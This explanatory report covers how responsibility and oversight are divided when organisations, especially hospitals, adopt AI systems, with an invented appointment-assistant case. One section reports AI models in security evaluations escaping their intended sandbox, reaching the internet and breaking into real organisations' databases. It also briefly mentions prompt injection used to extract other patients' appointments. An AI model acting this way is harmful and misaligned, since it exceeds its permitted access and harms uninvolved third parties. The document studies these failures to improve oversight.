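# Oversight Committees, Incident Reporting and Containment When an Organisation Adopts an AI System

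## What integrating an AI system involves and who takes part

Integrating an AI system means choosing it, testing it, connecting it to an organisation's work, bringing it into routine use and changing it later. An AI system here is software that works out from its input how to produce an answer, a prediction or an action, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Few organisations integrate a system alone. Usually one party pays for it, another builds it and a third runs it, and each knows things about it that the others do not.

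Many organisations have already made some progress in adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's latest survey on the subject, is based on answers from 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten reported that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. The survey also covered agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. At organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% of respondents reported that they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are employees' own descriptions, gathered by a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Only about 50 of the answers on agents came from healthcare, so they provide little evidence about hospitals.

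Better but older figures are available for hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, mostly to estimate how ill an inpatient might become. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports a survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% had connected it to their patient records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. Neither figure shows how many hospitals use assistants that answer patients without a staff member in between.

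### Funder, producer, operator

The funder pays for a system's development or adoption. It may be an investor, a grant-maker, a public body, or the budget holder inside the organisation. The funder may never work with the software, but its money tends to come with deadlines and conditions that affect how long people test the system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, addresses its guidance on responsible AI to financiers as well as to data suppliers, infrastructure providers and users.

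The producer builds or supplies the system, and there are often two. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose language model. A product vendor then turns that model into something a hospital can buy by writing its instructions, connecting it to calendars and records, and designing the screens. One such vendor, Canvas Medical, makes Hyperscribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Hyperscribe on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital that buys such a product signs a contract with the vendor and may have none with the developer.

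In this report, the operator is the organisation that runs the system in its own work. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a body that uses a system under its own authority. "Operator" covers both, as well as product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not someone who only pays for the system. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an overarching category. A clause of the Act about "operators" therefore concerns the vendor as much as the hospital.

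One organisation can fill several of these roles. Staff at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built their own assistant on the downloadable model Qwen3-235B and run it on the hospital's own server (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). The hospital is therefore both vendor and operator, and on the Act's wording probably both provider and deployer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that half of the American hospitals with predictive AI used models they had developed themselves, while 80% used models from the company that supplies their records software. Building in-house may become more common. Of the respondents surveyed by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build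 the function with AI coding tools.

### From need to retirement

An integration runs through roughly seven stages: need, purchase or construction, local testing, limited use, routine use, change and retirement. *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare* (Nair, Nygren and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the work in these stages. The researchers compared a general 14-step checklist for introducing innovations with 30 published articles, interviews with seven experts, and interviews with 11 people who had worked on four Swedish projects. Every step applied, but the checklist lacked a phase for the practical work between planning and use, and another for looking after the system once it was running. Four projects is a small sample, chosen partly because so few hospitals had an AI system in routine use, but the activities the paper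 lists are concrete.

Integration starts with using the organisation's own data to show what the problem is and how large it is, ideally before anyone favours a particular product. The organisation then decides whether to buy or build a system, which raises questions that don't come up in ordinary procurement. These include what data the model learned from, whether those data resemble the organisation's own, under what conditions the model can be retrained, and who is liable when a clinician follows or ignores its output. In one of the Swedish projects, the plan also named an owner inside the organisation who was responsible for the rollout, upkeep, later changes and the budget for all of it.

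Local testing means running the system on the organisation's own cases. The safest form is a silent trial, in which the system handles live cases and logs its output, but nobody acts on it. In limited use, a small group starts to rely on the system's output. Saint-Luc gave its assistant to 28 physicians in nine specialties for a month, and 64% of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over the next five months 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it.

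Voluntary feedback at Saint-Luc was lower in routine use than in the pilot, even as the number of users rose more than thirtyfold, and Griot and colleagues conclude that automated monitoring has to make up for the lost feedback. They measured adoption, not clinical outcomes, so steady use there is no evidence that the answers were safe. Healthcare Dive, drawing on the government figures, puts the share of American hospitals that report testing predictive AI for accuracy at 82%, testing it for bias at 74% and monitoring it after launch at 79%. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models.

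Change is a separate stage because it is ongoing. A new model version, a new permission or a new clinic can leave a tested system partly untested. The AI Act calls the larger changes "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

At retirement the organisation switches the system off permanently, decides what happens to the logs and to any data the vendor holds, and hands the work to people or to a replacement system. An expert whom Nair and colleagues interviewed wanted organisations to consider the loss of staff skills before buying. That loss matters at retirement, when people have to do by hand what they have not done for three years.

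### Why an AI system is harder to take over than ordinary software

A hospital that adopts a new billing program can test it thoroughly once, because the same entry produces the same invoice until somebody installs a new version. A system built on a language model may respond differently to the same input even when nobody has installed a new version, so testing it once may not be enough.

The same input can give different output, because the model normally chooses its words partly by chance. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short patient cases and submitted each one three times, in Chinese, to six commercial models. Depending on the model, all three answers gave the same level of urgency in 78% to 96% of cases. For three of the 25 true emergencies, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than emergency care in at least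 one of its three answers. The study used the public web versions at their default settings, and a vendor can usually reduce the variation. Still, a tester has to put the same case to the system several times, because one correct answer is weaker evidence than it would be for a billing program.

Performance also depends on where the system runs. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, warns that models developed in one institution may fail in another because patients, devices and documentation habits differ. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. GPT-5.5 flagged 53 of those, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged three, although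 the researchers had instructed all of them to escalate when in doubt. No tool or combination of tools met the target for working without a physician, which was to catch 80% of hazards and correctly clear 80% of harmless messages. The workflow that caught the most hazards (94%) raised 878 alerts per 1,000 messages, so clinicians would still have to read nearly everything.

Models did worse on the real Medicaid messages than in the urology test, where all six recognised at least 93% of emergencies. The two studies used different models, languages and areas of medicine, and Cai and colleagues tested newer versions in the urology study. But much of the gap probably comes from how the cases were written. The urology cases were complete and neatly written, while the Medicaid messages averaged 28 words and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of a set scripted by physicians. Another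 hospital would still have to test models on its own messages, because patients in the Medicaid sample visited emergency departments about four times as often as Medicaid adults generally.

The producer can also change the system remotely. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases. The original and three rounds of the vendor's own improvements all had median scores of 83% to 84%. When the team moved to newer underlying models, the median rose to about 95%. The vendor later sent simpler tasks to smaller, cheaper models, which cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% with no measurable loss of quality. These mostly favourable results come from the vendor's own preprint. The size of the jump matters to an operator because replacing a component that the hospital neither owns nor sees changed the product more than all the earlier visible redesign, and the next replacement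 may not be an improvement. Canvas tests its changes before release, but a hospital whose vendor does not would be running a different system under the same name. Saint-Luc avoids much of this by hosting the model itself on a server that cost $400,000, although Griot and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a smaller model would cost under $50,000.

Agents are harder to oversee because they act through other systems. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, someone may notice the error before acting on it, but an agent with access to the calendar will already have moved the appointment. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports that accuracy was rarely what held early adopters back. It gives as much weight to an agent's connections to hospital records and other agents, through which errors can spread. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents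 in drug development, concludes from its literature review that parts which work well alone can still make an unreliable system, so testing each part separately is not enough. The coverage it found in that literature is a little worrying, as about 87% of the sources discussed models drifting over time, but only 12% discussed security and the misuse of tools, and 4% discussed when an agent should need a person's approval to act.

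### An invented case: the hospital group's assistant

In a hypothetical example, staff at a group of four hospitals can no longer keep up with patients' messages. A charitable foundation, the funder, pays for an AI assistant for two years, on condition that all four hospitals use it by the end of the first year. A software vendor builds the assistant on a language model that another company, the model developer, trains and hosts. The vendor and the model developer are both producers. The hospital group is the operator, and its head of patient services is the system owner, the person responsible for the assistant day to day.

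The assistant reads messages that patients send through the hospitals' website. It may answer practical questions, such as where to park or whether to eat before a blood test, and it may book, move and cancel appointments. To do this, it can see a patient's name, contact details, referrals and appointments, but not test results or doctors' notes. It must not give medical advice. Any message that mentions a symptom, a medicine or distress must go to a nurse. This division of labour is plausible. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology*, a study of one Californian health system's messages, proposes much the same split between routine requests and urgent complaints, and adds that accuracy and safety still need checking in live use.

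The most serious failure would be treating an urgent message as routine. Suppose a patient writes that he can't make Tuesday's appointment and that his chest has been tight since the weekend, and asks to come next week instead. The assistant finds a free slot, moves the appointment and thanks him. No error appears, because the rescheduling succeeded. Hazards made up about 8% of the messages that Basu and colleagues studied, but they had excluded purely administrative ones. The group receives many messages about parking and rebooking, so the share would be lower and the dangerous messages harder to spot.

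If the assistant books the wrong hospital or cancels a scan while trying to move it, the mistake may waste a patient's morning. But if a model update makes the assistant misread dates, it can get hundreds of bookings wrong before a clinic notices that patients aren't arriving, and some of those patients will have been waiting for a diagnosis.

The assistant could disclose records even with the narrow access the group has allowed, since the name of a clinic can reveal an illness. Parents often write on behalf of their children, and a mother who asks about her sixteen-year-old daughter's next visit might learn of an appointment the girl had made in confidence. Someone could also try to make the model list another patient's appointments by putting instructions for it in a message, a trick known as prompt injection. Whether that works depends largely on how the vendor has limited the assistant's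 access.

Each of these is an incident if it leads to harm and a near miss otherwise. In every case, the nurse or clerk who first notices something odd probably can't tell whether the model changed the night before. The vendor or developer holds the record of such changes, if anyone keeps one.

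## How responsibility is divided among funders, producers and operators

Suppose the patient whose chest had been tight since the weekend has a heart attack before his new appointment. His family will want to know who was responsible, which could mean any of four things.

When people ask who is responsible for the assistant moving the appointment without passing the message to a nurse, they may be asking who caused it. The model developer may have changed the model, the vendor may have written loose instructions, the hospital group may have tested only tidy examples, or the foundation's deadline may have cut the testing short. More than one of these can be true. People may also be asking who had a duty to prevent it. A duty exists before anything goes wrong, so a vendor can neglect one for years without hurting anybody, and a hospital can do everything it should and still cause harm. They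 may want someone to answer for it by explaining to the family, a regulator or a court what happened, and by putting it right. Or they may be asking who will pay, which under an insurance policy or a contract can be a company that did nothing wrong.

An organisation can transfer some of these responsibilities but not others. If the vendor promises to reimburse the hospital group for claims, the vendor bears their cost. The group's staff still have to face the family, and they were the people best placed to read that morning's messages.

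### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, February 2026) sets out what the OECD expects of companies along the chain, from investors to users. Due diligence here means continually identifying harm a company might be involved in, preventing it, and accounting for the company's response. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD treats it as separate from legal liability. It still has some force because governments have committed to promoting the underlying standards and run National Contact Points, offices that handle alleged breaches.

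The OECD sorts companies into three overlapping groups by what they do. Suppliers of inputs, including investors and probably the foundation, provide data, code, computing power, hardware or capital. Companies in the AI system's lifecycle, such as the vendor and the model developer, design, build, test, deploy or run it. Users, such as the hospital group, apply the system in their own operations. A hospital that modified a model for its own purposes could also count as a lifecycle company. Most of the practical examples concern lifecycle companies, so foundations and hospitals get less guidance.

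All of them should take the same six steps, repeatedly and in parallel. For the hospital group these would look roughly as follows:

1. Write responsible conduct into policies and management, for instance by naming a system owner.
2. Identify and assess possible harms. The OECD ranks them by gravity, reach, likelihood and how far anyone can undo them, so a missed heart attack comes before a wasted morning even if wasted mornings are far more common.
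3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harms.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell patients, staff and the public what the group has found and done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one, when someone has suffered harm.

How much a company has to do depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop, prevent it from happening again and remedy the damage. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, remedy its share of the damage and use its influence over the others involved, which the OECD calls leverage. A company whose only involvement is a direct link to the harm through a supplier or customer should use its leverage to get that company to prevent the harm and provide a remedy, but does not owe a remedy itself.

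Contribution is the hardest of these to judge. The OECD counts a company as contributing if it played a substantial part in causing the harm, made it easier for another company to cause it, or gave that company an incentive to do so. In one of its examples, a firm sells worker-monitoring software that flags negative remarks about the employer to a company with a record of illegal union-busting. The seller contributes to the dismissals that follow, because the intended use was likely to do harm, the product lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. If a university obtains the same software for a study and then uses it to monitor its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect that use.

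In another example, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer from looking at graphic pictures all day. The developer is only linked to that harm, but it can come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images and does nothing about the harm.

The foundation's responsibility in the hospital case therefore depends on how its deadline affected testing. If staff skipped a round of testing because the money would otherwise have stopped, the deadline gave them an incentive to take the risk, and the foundation probably contributed to the harm. If they had time to test and didn't, the foundation is at most linked to the harm. The foundation may never learn whether staff had time to test.

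OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed with the OECD's guidance, mainly because it does not list and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. The network also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users and possible misusers of AI, or spell out where other laws and standards fall short, particularly on consulting affected people and providing remedy. It still recommends the guidance to campaigners, who can cite it in complaints.

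The complaint that the OECD guidance omits harms is only partly fair. The OECD chose not to tie the guidance to particular risks to keep it from becoming outdated, and it does list high-risk uses, including decisions on access to healthcare. But its skin cancer example concerns the people who label the images, not the patients whose cancer the detector might miss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

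The AI Act is binding, but its heavier duties cover only high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they start for deployers on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

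The provider has most of the responsibility before a system reaches a hospital. Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires it to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider does this through a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements for a stated purpose.

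The deployer's duties begin when it uses the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which gives the text as it stood before this summer's amendments, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, keep that data relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the hospital case, the vendor and the model developer hold the logs, so the group might have none to examine under this duty.

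The group's assistant may fall outside these rules, because booking appointments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the list does include emergency triage of patients, and the assistant already sorts messages by whether a nurse needs to see them. Before it buys, the group should ask a lawyer whether that sorting amounts to triage, because the answer also determines what happens when its own staff change the assistant.

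### When an operator becomes a provider

Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

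None of these requires a programmer. Suppose the appointment assistant is not high-risk when the hospital group buys it. A few months later, the nurses ask to see the worst cases first, and someone adds an instruction to rank messages by urgency. The change takes an afternoon and will probably help patients. It may also turn the assistant into a triage system and make the hospital group its provider.

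The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Under the July amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Vendors' lawyers will presumably put that prohibition into every contract they can, and an operator that ignores it would take on a provider's duties without knowing the system as a provider does.

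Substantial modification is harder to identify, because the test is whether the original assessment foresaw the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through hypothetical cases for CERRE, a think tank whose project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If a retailer adapts a tool for screening job applicants to assess its own staff for promotion, with new data and an added video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Schnurr is less sure about a retailer that only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings, or a vendor that changes the tool's accuracy by replacing the underlying model. Hyperscribe's scores jumped after a replacement of that kind. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to repeat the work later.

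His hospital case is more troubling, because nobody in it does anything wrong. Four vendors each supply one system. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, the second advises on anaesthetic doses, the third warns when a patient on the ward deteriorates, and the fourth helps allocate beds. The ward system uses the pre-surgery risk score to set its alarm thresholds. The vendor of the risk score then releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients, within limits announced in advance. A "high-risk" score now refers to a different set of patients, so the ward alarm may get worse even though its vendor has not changed it. Probably no single system has undergone a substantial modification. The hospital knows how the systems connect and the vendor of the risk score knows when the score changes, but Article 25 does not by itself ensure that either has both pieces of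 information.

The rules are even harder to apply to agents. A general-purpose assistant with access to an organisation's systems might gradually take on high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes fits this case poorly because it assumes that somebody decided on the new purpose.

There is a similar gap between the vendor and the model developer. A vendor may fine-tune a model, or train it further on the vendor's own data, without changing it enough for the law to treat it as a new model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility for compliance then seems to stay with the original developer, which did not make the change, unless the vendor markets the result under its own name. The law firm adds that the fine-tuned model can have different biases and risks, and that it is possible that no one updates the documentation.

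### What funders can know, influence and pay for

A funder rarely sees the system at work, but it alone sets the deadline, chooses which costs its money may cover, and can release the money in stages. Before awarding a grant, it can read the project plan and ask who will monitor the system once it is running. Afterwards, most of its information comes from the grantee, which has reason to report success if it hopes for another grant.

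The OECD recommends that investors ask companies for a clear reason for adopting AI, include possible harms in their risk assessments, and raise concerns with companies directly. If that fails, they can file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell their stake. The OECD considers early investors especially influential because they help to shape a project. The money behind that influence has also grown, with venture capital for AI rising from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. The evidence that such pressure works is weak. The OECD cites a coalition of investors that has approached 44 companies without public AI principles since 2022, and credits it with helping to push 14 more companies to announce some. Publishing principles takes little effort, and we cannot tell from the number of announcements whether any of those companies now tests its systems better.

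Grants are a closer match for the hospital case. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) examines 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, made up of foundations, charities, technology companies and government agencies. The programmes were worth about $410 million in total and supported projects for three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half. The researchers found a notable lack of funding for the period after deployment. Google asked applicants to its AI Impact Challenge how they would sustain their work after the grant but did not say whether it might help. The Canadian and Swedish development agencies expected teams in a climate programme to find that money themselves.

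In many of the documents, funders also rewarded building more than upkeep. Google's criteria, for example, were impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability. Funders that wanted applicants to involve the people a project was for mostly asked for consultation, often at a late stage. The exceptions included the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets and asked applicants to ensure that the local community would keep maintaining and using them, and Wellcome's mental health prize for Africa, which gave engagement 10% of an applicant's score. Some company funders were also suppliers. Microsoft's AI for Earth programme offered grantees time on Microsoft's own cloud, and a funder that is also the supplier can know much more than a foundation that only gives money.

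Lin and colleagues show that a project could satisfy many of these funders without any plan for who would monitor the system in its third year. They found the documents through web searches, and most came from American funders. They read funders' announcements rather than the final contracts and did not follow the projects, so the study cannot show that short grants led to failures.

The foundation's two years of funding are slightly more than the median in the study, but the same gap follows them, and the money could run out just as the vendor moves to a new model. The foundation could hold back a tenth of the grant and release it only for monitoring the assistant and shutting it down, which includes recovering the records and hiring clerks to answer messages by hand. A tenth is arbitrary, but it is important that nobody can spend the money on the rollout, because a hospital that must find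 money for extra clerks on the day it switches the assistant off has a reason to leave it on. The foundation could also drop its calendar deadline and let each hospital start once it has passed its own tests. It could promise in writing that the group will not lose its funding for reporting a fault or pausing the assistant.

The AI Act does not cover funders who only provide money. However, a foundation that commissioned an assistant and offered it to hospitals under its own name could qualify as a provider under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, even if it charged nothing.

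The argument for going further is that funders create risks through their terms but now bear little of the resulting harm. A foundation can take credit for four hospitals in one year while patients and nurses suffer the consequences. It may also have more money for a remedy than a young vendor. However, funders often lack the expertise to judge an AI system, and a foundation that faced claims over individual messages might micromanage hospitals or fund only those with large legal departments. A hospital could also use the funder's accountability as an excuse.

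These objections are strong against making funders liable for everything a system does, but much weaker against holding them responsible for the conditions they set, the safeguards they refused to pay for and the warnings they received. If the foundation reads in a quarterly report that nurses are missing messages and still insists on opening the fourth hospital on schedule, it cannot reasonably claim that it lacked the expertise to understand the problem.

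### Should responsibility follow the cheapest prevention?

An argument from the economics of accident law offers one rule for every party: responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the least cost. Guido Calabresi, the legal scholar most closely associated with it, called that party the cheapest cost avoider. The argument runs like this:

1. The purpose of assigning responsibility is to keep the combined cost of harms and precautions as low as possible.
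2. A party that has to bear the cost of a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent.
3. For each kind of harm, one party can take the necessary precaution more cheaply than anyone else.
4. It is possible to tell in advance which party that is.
5. So that party should bear the responsibility for that kind of harm.

Some invented figures show its appeal. Suppose the vendor could send every message that mentions a body part to a nurse, at a cost of €5,000 a year including the nurses' extra time, while the hospital group would have to spend €60,000 on a clerk to reread everything. If the vendor has to pay for missed emergencies, it will add the rule. If the group has to pay, it might hire the clerk, or decide the clerk is too expensive and hire nobody.

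But the patient could have called an ambulance at no cost, so a crude reading of the rule makes him responsible for his own heart attack, which few people would accept. A defender can reply that he did not know how serious his symptoms were or that software was reading his message, and that the cost of prevention includes the cost of finding out. That is a good reply, but it makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because the main dispute is often about who could have known what at low cost. Many people would also reject the first premise. They think the family deserves an explanation and a remedy whether or not this reduces total costs, and the OECD's sixth step reflects much the same view.

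The second premise fails if the party cannot pay. A start-up with €200,000 in the bank has little more to fear from a claim for €10 million than from one for €200,000.

The third premise fits AI systems least well, because prevention often takes two parties. In Schnurr's surgical case, the precaution requires the vendor of the risk score to tell the hospital about the update and the hospital to recheck the ward alarm. Neither step works without the other, so there is no single cheapest avoider.

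The rule also gives parties a reason to avoid gaining the ability to prevent harm, because that ability makes them responsible. Under this rule, a foundation that never asks for monitoring reports stays ignorant and therefore blameless. The obvious fix is to judge parties by what they could have learned with reasonable effort, which is roughly how a sensible court would treat negligence. The OECD adds the safeguard that no company should shift its own responsibility to others.

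The rule works better for assigning responsibility for individual precautions than for whole harms. A group of organisations can usually work out who could make a particular check with the least effort, and they can write it down beforehand. An accident this year shows what can happen when they don't agree on this in advance.

### The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers by having them hunt for a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. A contractor, Irregular, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

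Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations. Three organisations were affected. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it went looking after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

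Several parties could have prevented this with little effort. Either Irregular or Anthropic could have checked for an open connection before the exercises began, watched the logs as the tests ran, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic also wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where the models could search, and it thinks clearer wording would probably have kept them off the internet. The affected organisations could have used stronger passwords.

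A least-cost rule is hard to apply here. One sentence in a prompt may have been the easiest precaution, but nobody had a particular reason to write it while both companies believed that the environment was sealed. Either company could easily have checked the connection, so the rule does not settle which of them should have done so, and when two organisations can each easily make a check, each may assume that the other has. Applied strictly to the passwords, the rule might put part of the responsibility on the victims, who did not know that an exercise was taking place.

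Anthropic named its contractor, Irregular, but described the misunderstanding as mutual and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a commitment about future duties. The published account does not cover what the contract required or who will pay for the damage. It also gives only Anthropic's version, although Irregular was conducting its own investigation and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

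The OpenAI case needed different precautions because the company's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which checking for an open connection beforehand would not have revealed.

### A RACI matrix for the hospital group

A RACI matrix is a simple way to make sure every check belongs to someone. Each row is a task and each column is a party. R, for responsible, marks whoever does the work, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A, for accountable, marks whoever answers for the result. C marks parties the others must consult beforehand, and I marks parties they must inform. Several parties can share an R, but each row should have exactly one A, because two accountable parties can each leave a check to the other.

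| Task | Foundation | Model developer | Vendor | System owner | Oversight committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rollout deadline | A, R | – | C | C | C |
| Test the assistant on the group's own messages | – | – | C | A, R | I |
| Approve it for use | I | – | C | R | A |
| Warn of a new model version | – | R | A, R | I | I |
| Decide whether to accept the new version | – | – | C | R | A |
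| Read a daily sample of messages that no nurse saw | – | – | I | A, R | I |
| Keep the logs and hand them over | – | R | A, R | I | – |
| Suspend the assistant | I | – | I | R | A |
| Contact patients after an error | I | – | C | A, R | I |
| Pay for monitoring and shutdown | A, R | – | – | C | I |

The model developer may be the only party that knows when the model will change, so it has to warn the vendor. The vendor is still accountable to the hospital group, because the group has a contract with the vendor and none with the developer. If the developer gives no warning, the vendor has to answer to the group for choosing a supplier on terms that allowed this.

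The last row applies only for the two years of the grant. After that, the A has to pass to a budget holder in the hospital group, and the group should name that person before it signs. Much of the work falls on the system owner, who has an R in six of the ten rows and already runs patient services. If she has no time to read the daily sample of messages she is assigned, the group should either pay someone else to read it or let the assistant handle fewer messages on its own.

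### The contract terms behind the matrix

In four rows the A belongs to an outside party. The hospital group's table does not bind a foundation or a vendor, so their duties have to be written into the grant agreement and the vendor's contract. The AI Act helps only with the agreement between the vendor and the model developer. If the assistant is high-risk, Article 25 requires them to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements. The hospital group has to negotiate its own terms with the vendor.

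The first of these is notice. The vendor should tell the group within a fixed time, say 24 hours, about any fault that could affect message sorting or patients' privacy, including faults it discovers at other hospitals. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday. That is a long delay if an assistant is booking appointments all weekend. The group should have to report problems to the vendor just as quickly, since its nurses will often see them first.

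The group may not control the logs, so the contract should entitle it to copies that its staff can read, for at least six months and also after the contract ends. Each entry should show which version of the model and of the vendor's instructions produced the reply. Otherwise, the nurse who notices something odd still can't find out whether either had changed the night before.

A clause on version changes should give the group advance warning (perhaps 30 days), a chance to test the new version on its own messages, and the right to stay on the old version for a while if the tests go badly. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice straight afterwards. The vendor can only promise what the developer allows, so the group should ask how long the developer keeps old versions available. The clause should also require staff to ask the vendor before they give the assistant a new task, so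 that somebody can notice if the change, such as ranking messages by urgency, could turn the group into a provider.

A right to audit lets the group inspect the vendor's test results, record of changes and list of subcontractors. Most hospitals lack the staff to audit a model developer, and few developers would allow it. When a business partner discloses too little, the OECD suggests using existing outside assessments while continuing to press for more disclosure. These assessments are a weaker check than an audit, so a group that has nothing else from the vendor should rely more on its own tests.

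An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Each party should cover harm from what it controls, so the vendor covers harm from changes it did not announce, and the group covers harm from alerts its nurses ignored. The group should also ask for proof of insurance, because an indemnity is worth little if the vendor cannot pay. An indemnity also depends on the other clauses, because without logs the group will have trouble proving that an unannounced change caused a missed heart attack.

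A vendor may refuse some of these terms, and may itself have little bargaining power with the model developer. The OECD notes that only a handful of companies develop general-purpose models, so customers can find it difficult or impossible to walk away from them. The foundation has leverage that the hospital group lacks, because it can make these terms a condition of funding, so that a vendor that refuses them loses the sale.

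## The oversight committee and its powers

In the hospital group's matrix, the oversight committee is accountable for approving and suspending the assistant and for accepting new versions of it. It can be accountable for these decisions only if it has the power to make them. An oversight committee is a standing group with written authority to approve, restrict, suspend or retire an organisation's AI systems. Many groups that meet to discuss AI have none of these powers.

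A hospital's oversight committee has authority if the system owner must switch off the AI assistant when the committee decides it must stop. If the owner first has to ask the chief executive whether to follow that decision, the committee is an advisory body.

CommonSpirit Health, an American system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee with people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel of executives, CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and writes notes. The committee dropped the vendor because it could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI so far, while CommonSpirit has 260 AI tools in use. If all of those went through the committee, it has turned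 down about one proposal in sixteen. The figures don't show whether it refused the right ones. Refusing a proposal, or a vendor whose contract is up for renegotiation, is also easier than suddenly stopping a tool that staff are using.

Other hospitals place the decision outside the committee. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026), a law firm's guide for hospital boards, proposes a committee that assesses AI systems and recommends what to do with them but approves nothing. Under this proposal, the chief information or technology officer approves low-risk administrative tools, the chief executive approves clinical ones, and the board must approve agents. The committee at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral (Batchelder and Dale, *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*). Neither committee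 fully meets the definition of an oversight committee used here.

The case for the advisory model is that one executive can decide faster than ten people and can't blame a group for the decision, and that Ontario law already makes the board responsible for monitoring what the hospital does. But in the Ontario model, the officer who approves low-risk tools also chairs the committee, so for those tools the committee advises its own chair. An executive who has promised a foundation four hospitals in a year is also badly placed to weigh a warning if acting on it would break that promise.

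A hospital could let the committee suspend risky systems but leave their approval to an executive or the board. This works well for the appointment assistant, because clerks can answer messages for a few days if the committee was too cautious. It works less well for a system that warns nurses about deteriorating patients, since switching that off can also do harm.

### Bodies that resemble an oversight committee

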